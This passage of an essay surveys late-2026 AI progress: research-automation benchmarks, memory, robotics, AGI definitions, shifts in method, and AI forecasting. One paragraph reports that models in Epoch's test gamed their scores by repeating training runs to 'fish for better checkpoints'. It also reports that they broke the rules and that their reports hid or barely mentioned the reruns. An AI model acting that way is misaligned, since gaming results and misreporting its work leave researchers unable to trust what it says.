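3. The first model studies the report and designs the next experiment. It stops when it has used 40 hours on one processor or when five days have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and paid them to read up on the subject first. At least two experts worked on each of the eight problems under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard of comparison. A model's efficiency is

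multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time,

where both times are for reaching the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model's typical attempt with the best human one, which put the model at a disadvantage.

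*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the other test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each given 3,000 hours of processor time and told to invent a better way of training a language model. The target was the improvement from a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement and Fable 5 achieved 2%, too little to count as progress. On a generous reading Sol's figure was 35%, but its method slowed training, and part of the gain came from breaking the rules.

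| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's training-method test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Raise the score on a set problem | Invent a new training method |
| Method to beat | A deliberately weak one | A strong existing one |
| Human comparison | The best of at least two experts under the same limits | A successful published method |
| Processor time per attempt | 40 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Something new required | No | Yes |
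| Best result | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency | 15% of the human improvement |

A participant could do very well on TasteVal without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions. About 20% of the experts' submissions adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. TasteVal shows that AI is good at improving a score with known techniques, but it doesn't show whether people are better at inventing new ones in a few days.

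Epoch's human comparison is also much harder to match because the paper was chosen for a method that had worked, while most attempts to invent a training method probably lead to nothing. A fairer test would give several human teams the same 3,000 hours and count how many succeed. Still, the models lacked more than ideas, since newer models that had probably read the paper during training couldn't fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning its source, and Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

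Both original models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that one would score higher by chance. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its report barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. A researcher who uses such a system has to check everything it reports, which takes up much of the time it saves. Jaffe and Sherburn found a milder version of the same weakness. The best human experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments to measure this variation.

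TasteVal gives participants a quick and reliable score after each experiment, which real research often does not. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the score visible, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions.

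Neither test covers the choice of what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so the model was clearly worse than people and may not have been much better than guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of 2025 and compared them with what people published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure penalizes originality, because a good idea that nobody published in 2026 would count as a miss.

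AI can speed up research even if it can't invent methods, because much of the work is programming and trying known techniques. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing no clear bottleneck ahead. Jaffe and Sherburn think progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. Their data fit either view, since efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of final results has doubled only about every fifteen months.

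### Memory and the ten-ability score

The AGI score by Hendrycks and colleagues gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a well-educated adult would get 10 on each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
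| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, but abilities may not combine that way in practice. An assistant who knows everything but remembers nothing from yesterday would be less than half as useful as a normal one for running a long project. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5's total would have been zero, because it scored zero for storing memories.

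GPT-5 is more than a year old, and several of its scores must be out of date, especially the one for reasoning about new problems. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 would do better with a good harness, above all on memory, but he doubted that it would reach 100%. He also thought 100% might not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

The zero reflects the design of language models. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so whatever it learns during a conversation stays in its *context*, the text it can use at one time. Todd estimated that a context could hold about a week's experience. After that, the model depends on notes that the harness saves, and it has to record the right information and look it up when needed. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, in the harness that kept its reasoning, shows that such workarounds can succeed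 within one small game. But a game that short cannot test the kind of learning that someone does over five years in a job, including a great deal that they never think to write down.

AI also needs much more data than people do. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about a hundred thousand times as many. This comparison leaves out the child's years of sight, sound and touch. Once trained, however, a model can learn something small and new very quickly, as Astra did with the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

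AI still has more trouble with larger games, such as *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the gap with human players is still wide.

| Game, at its highest difficulty | Best model tested | Top human players (estimated) |
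| --- | --- | --- |
| *Slay the Spire* | 20% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2* | 35% (GPT-6 Astra) | About 95% |

The sequel came out in 2026, so models' training data contained much less about it, yet they did reasonably well. Their skill at the original therefore does not come only from years of online advice. Top players have practised for a very long time, so part of their lead may come from experience that models had no chance to gain. An average player would be an easier comparison.

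### Long projects and physical work

By METR's measure, GPT-6 Astra can complete software tasks that take a person about a week. Longer projects also require noticing when a plan is failing and changing it. TasteVal gives some evidence that models are getting better at this. In the last quarter of the computing time, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts still improved their results, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models often stopped trying new approaches after their first working solution and only adjusted its settings.

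AI has also improved at ordinary computer use, but it still makes too many mistakes to work without close supervision. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Evidence about business is thinner. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to set up a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take at most twenty minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about parks and water projects before the work went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his business students had handed this in. But he stopped the experiment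 before the newsletter had any customers, partly because he feared it would take their money without giving them much in return. The model estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

Physical work has long been AI's weakest area, as Moravec pointed out in 1988, but language models are now useful there too. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Fable 5.2 did better than other leading language models and most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic also showed the model using real robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture, although Anthropic had not trained it for some of these tasks.

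Ranking machines against each other doesn't show how far they are behind people at tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap, which almost any adult can do. Simulations also leave out worn parts, slippery surfaces and children who run into the room. Waymo's cars, probably the most successful robots outside factories, work in the real world but still occasionally need remote help from a person. Plumbers and nurses face more varied situations than taxis do, and they have to use their hands.

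### Has AGI arrived?

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman implied in September that AI had reached AGI, but neither defined the term. Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there and calls it "jagged AGI" because it is far above people at some tasks and well below them at others. In early 2026, Todd said plainly that AI had not reached AGI.

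| Definition of AGI | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Mollick: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost met, in his view |
| Google DeepMind: as good as the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not met in DeepMind's 2025 update, which called AI "emerging" AGI |
| Hinton: at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Not met |
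| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Not met by GPT-5, at 57% |

Much of the disagreement comes from these definitions. Mollick leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Someone who includes those can accept every result he reports and still say that AGI is a long way off. Most definitions of AGI also require a single system, but the best model can differ from task to task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch's scale but only 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A company can use a different model for each task, so the gap between people and the best AI systems together is smaller than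 the gap for any one of them.

OpenAI's definition also depends on which work counts. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, aims to cover the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* to tests like this, which choose fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They think the best models are worth their price only in certain fields, so the 206 tasks in their benchmark cover subjects such as chip design, law and finance and leave out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to find out where AI is most valuable, but it can't show whether AI outperforms people at the majority of valuable work, which requires a broader sample.

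Todd and Mollick have similar definitions, so the difference between "no" and "almost" is partly about facts. Some of the difference is due to timing. When Todd wrote, the best models could do programming tasks of several hours, and within the year they could do a week's work. Todd also rejected the argument that models are already intelligent enough and only lack the right harness. He thought some of the gaps looked like gaps in skill, and that a harness nobody has built yet does not count anyway. Later results on ARC-AGI-3 support the argument he rejected, at least for games. The argument explains Epoch's results less well, because better memory would not obviously have stopped Astra from mistaking its own error for a discovery.

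Another factual question is how much human correction AI work needs. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and he found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. One expert could supervise a great deal of AI work if a few comments are enough, but much less if they have to check every claim, as Owen and Bye did. Mollick's examples can't show which case is more common, because he chose them himself and already knew what good work in them looks like.

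## How to judge whether a further change of method will close the gap

Epoch AI's office tests don't show whether language models will meet the remaining requirements after another year or two of similar training, or keep missing the hardest ones until somebody finds a new method.

### The case for present methods

The best argument for keeping the current method is that neural networks trained on large amounts of data have already passed many supposed limits. Developers have added to the method since 2012, but they have never had to abandon it. A good harness may also make up for what the network lacks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this for memory. Mistral Large, a language model with fixed parameters, attempted 97 tasks that depended on knowledge it did not have. It succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes on its own experience, 17.0% with stored instructions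 and 28.9% with notes that a Claude model had built up.

Notes therefore help, and one model can use another's. But most attempts still failed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also found that methods which change only a model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks.

### What may be missing

The most popular candidate for a missing ingredient is lasting learning, the ability to keep improving after training ends. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points out that AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be a waste of money if a system that learns as people do were close, because such a system could learn these skills on the job. This is a good reason to doubt that humanlike learning is near, but a weaker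 reason to doubt that AI could do most office work, since a company has to teach a model Excel only once before making a million copies.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He argues that the world is far too complex for any system to learn in advance, so systems have to keep updating what they know. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material destroys older abilities. Sutton, who has co-founded a company to solve this problem, calls it "totally curable".

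LeCun's candidate is a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, so that a system can try out plans before acting. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues want it to predict a compact description of a scene instead of every pixel. When a glass falls off a table, nobody can predict where each splinter will land, but a planner only needs to know that the glass will break. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU CDS, 2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and others that adjusts while planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected. Such a model would be most useful in physical work, where AI is weakest. World models may not need a separate method, however, because GPT-6 Astra wrote its own working models of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

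Others think, as Dreyfus did, that a system needs a body. Systems turned out not to need one for conversation, but they may for plumbing and nursing. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a suitable test, which is whether a machine can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen.

The case for symbolic reasoning has become stronger in mathematics. A neural network can generate many arguments and use a proof checker, a symbolic program with explicit rules, to keep only the valid ones, but most office work has no such checker.

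Sutskever, whose network won the ImageNet contest, also expects new ideas to matter more. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

### Leaving the search to AI

People don't need to know what is missing if AI systems can find it themselves. Much research consists of trying many variations and keeping what works, which AI can do day and night. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) report Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could have found many past improvements in training data simply by testing them.

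One objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it. A more direct objection is that the models in Epoch AI's October test fell far short of one recent human method.

### A different goal

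Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to beat people at any human task and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. In theory, they rely mainly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every problem. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, and they see no reason for the same AI to fold laundry.

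The theorem is weak support for the case for specialists because it covers all conceivable problems and not just real ones. Guerzhoy made much the same objection to the intractability proof. Claude Fable 5.2's robot results also count against the case for specialists. Chollet's proposal to measure the speed of learning doesn't depend on that case, but employers would still need to know which tasks a machine can do.

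### Five past changes of method

The founders of AI relied on general search through symbols. The field has changed its leading method five times since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, on a generous count.

| New method | From idea to dominance | Who foresaw it | What it closed | What it left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert systems | 1965 to about 1980 | Edward Feigenbaum, who built an early one for chemistry | Narrow technical advice | Common sense, unforeseen cases |
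| Statistical learning | 1959 to the mid-1990s | Turing, with his "child machine" | Reading print and handwriting | Recognising everyday objects |
| Deep learning | 1986 to 2012 | Shannon in outline, later Hinton and LeCun | Photographs, speech, go | Open-ended language |
| Large language models | 2017 to about 2022 | A few researchers, mainly at OpenAI | Fluent text, exam questions | Long chains of reasoning |
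| Reasoning models | 2022 to about 2025 | In part, the paper that introduced the MATH benchmark | Hard mathematics, long programming tasks | Lasting memory, new research methods, most physical work |

The delays seem to be getting shorter, but this depends on what counts as the idea. Neural networks were predicting words by about 2000, and reinforcement learning is older. Expert systems and reasoning models extended the previous method rather than replacing it, so a stricter count of changes of method would leave them out.

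In each case the idea was in print years before it became dominant, so the next one may already be in print. But this doesn't help much in identifying it, because the table leaves out the ideas of the same age that failed. Even in Müller and Bostrom's survey, cognitive science got more votes than neural networks.

### How much came from scale and how much from new ideas

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the past progress due to better methods from the progress due to more computation. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling formula in which the same amount of text or number of parameters counts for more each year. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months).

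Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms therefore had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more computation. Developers also increased the computation they used roughly a million times. These gains amount to 4.3 orders of magnitude from algorithms and 6 from computing power. A second calculation, based on how much each factor improved the models' predictions, found that scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the progress.

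Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small networks and removed one improvement at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because some of them did the same job.

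They found most of the rest in one change of design. Before 2017 the leading networks for text were LSTMs, which read one word at a time and carry a running summary. In a *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, each word can draw directly on the others. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM at one level of accuracy and 29 times less at a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extended to the budgets of 2023, an early transformer's advantage comes to 352 times. Better allocation of computation between network size and training text adds a factor of 3.7, and the smaller improvements add 2.6:

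352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

On a logarithmic scale, the change of design accounts for 72% of this total. The figure of 352 is uncertain, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's advantage at only about seven times, with a range of 3 to 46.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, scale and new methods largely complement each other. The transformer made additional computing power more useful, and companies needed that power to get most of the transformer's benefit. A future method might likewise look unimpressive, or even worse than the old one, in a small-scale test. This is also a problem for automated research, because thousands of AIs doing research would still have to share the computers big enough for the decisive experiments.

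To separate the effects of data and design, Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as 12.0 times more computation would have, and better designs as much as 3.7 times more. Patel and Han warn that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models. None of these three studies covers the reinforcement learning behind many of the gains since 2024, so they can't show whether the next gains will need a new method.

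### Forecasting from a record of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

He started with a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, there were 64 failures, and the chance for the next year is 1 in 66. The chance of success within the 16 years to 2036 is then 20%.

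Davidson thought this was far too high, because with no failures at all the rule gives 1/2. Nobody should have given AI an even chance of succeeding in its first year. He replaced the 2 with a number *X*, so that the chance starts at 1/*X* and falls to 1/(*X* + *n*) after *n* failures. The chance of success within the next *m* years is then

1 − (*X* + *n* − 1) / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

From the history of other ambitious technologies, he judged that *X* should be between 100 and 1,000. His central value of 300 gives a chance of 1 − 363/379, or 4%, by 2036. He also counted attempts by growth in research staff or computing power instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so each year included more attempts, which raised the chance. His weighted average was 8% by 2036, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

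The result depends mainly on *X*, which is a matter of judgement. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a "first trial" with a definite probability makes no sense. The method also ignores partial success by design. At the end of 2026, the 4% version gives about 3% for the next ten years, because it counts six years of rapid progress as six more failures. Davidson meant the figure as a starting point to combine with other evidence.

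### An illustration with changes of method

The same reasoning works with changes of method in place of years. The following sum is only an illustration, and its inputs are rough:

1. Five changes in 70 years are 0.714 per decade. If they come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−0.714), or 51%. Three changes in the last 14 years are 2.143 per decade, which gives 88%.
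2. None of the five closed the gap. Laplace's rule therefore gives the next one a chance of 1/(5 + 2), or 1 in 7.
3. The expected number of *sufficient* changes in ten years is 0.714/7 = 0.102 at the slower rate and 2.143/7 = 0.306 at the faster one. The chance of at least one is about 10% or 26%.

Changing the assumptions moves the answer a long way.

| Assumption | Slower rate | Faster rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
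| As above | 10% | 26% |
| Reasoning models don't count as a change of method | 9% | 21% |
| The first change had a 1 in 10 chance of sufficing, not 1 in 2 | 5% | 13% |
| The next change has a 1 in 3 chance, because the remaining gap is smaller | 21% | 51% |
| There is also a 30% chance that present methods close the gap within ten years | 37% | 48% |

The faster rate is probably too high, because the 14-year period was chosen to start with the arrival of deep learning. Starting a year later would leave two changes in 13 years.

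The 1 in 7 is the weakest number because it rests on the assumption that the next change faces the same gap as expert systems did in 1980, and much of that gap has since closed. But five methods have failed on the tasks that remain, which may be the hardest. The last row also leaves out the assumption that a change is necessary. How often methods change is of little relevance to anyone who expects scaling to be enough.

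### Questions for a proposed method

These odds say nothing about any particular proposal. For that, it helps to ask:

- Which measured deficit does it address?
- Does it do better than spending the same money on scaling or on a better harness?
- Does its advantage grow with the size of the model?
- Do the gains carry over to tasks its inventors did not choose?
- What result would show that it had failed?

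Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, make a proposal for lasting learning that can serve as an example. Their method uses a model as its own teacher:

1. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question together with a worked example.
2. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes an answer.
3. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student gave the word "refund" 10% and the teacher gives it 80%, the student's figure goes up.
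4. After enough practice, the student can do the task without the example.

The student model trains on its own answers, and the teacher is nearly the same model, so the parameters should change less than in ordinary training. This should reduce forgetting.

The deficit is clear, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues. The method addresses only part of it, because someone still has to supply the worked examples, whereas a new employee usually notices what is worth remembering.

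The comparison with simpler methods is less favourable. Making the student write out answers takes more computation than training it on finished text, and the simpler training may cause less forgetting than people fear. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued the ordinary training of six models on newer text, and in five of them accuracy on older facts also improved. Saved notes are another alternative, as the experiment with Mistral Large showed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, though unreliable rewards easily misled it. These experiments used different models and tasks, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods.

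The advantage may grow with scale, because the teacher has to learn from an example in its context and larger models have generally been better at that. Testing the method on models of several sizes would show whether the advantage keeps growing.

There is more doubt about whether it carries over to other tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) studies related methods in reasoning models and links their failures to "forking suppression", in which training discourages a model from branching into another line of thought. Those methods aimed to improve mathematics, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues want to add new knowledge and skills, so the problem may not affect both equally. But teaching a model a company's procedures would not be worthwhile if it made the model worse at revising its reasoning.

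A decisive test would be to teach one model a hundred office procedures, one after another, over several months. The proposal would fail if the model could no longer perform the early procedures, or if the same model with well-kept notes did as well for the same money. Success would close an important part of the memory gap, but it would not give robots the manual skill needed for work such as plumbing.

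### Asking AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts cheaply. An AI forecaster is usually a language model in a harness that makes it search for evidence, divide up the question and combine several estimates. Alexander used one to estimate the chance that colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, but this agreement does not show that the estimates are right.

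On forecasting questions whose outcomes are known, the best AI systems do about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

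A newer contest used current human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. The margin had been about 20 points a year earlier. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every individual system.

This skill may not extend to new AI methods. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI forecasting systems' great advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). But the past frequency of a change of method closing the gap is zero out of five, and more research won't add to it.

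The question is also conditional, because it asks what would happen *if* developers adopted a method. According to Alexander, about a year ago AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts think they still trail the top superforecasters. The institute is testing the AI forecasters on a strategy game, *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with the history of AI.

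Human and machine forecasters have both been poor at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90.

AI forecasters could be more useful on smaller questions, such as whether self-distillation will still beat saved notes in a model ten times larger. Researchers could collect hundreds of these forecasts before running their experiments and score them within months. That would show whether the forecasters can judge new methods before anyone relies on them to predict when AI will close the gap.
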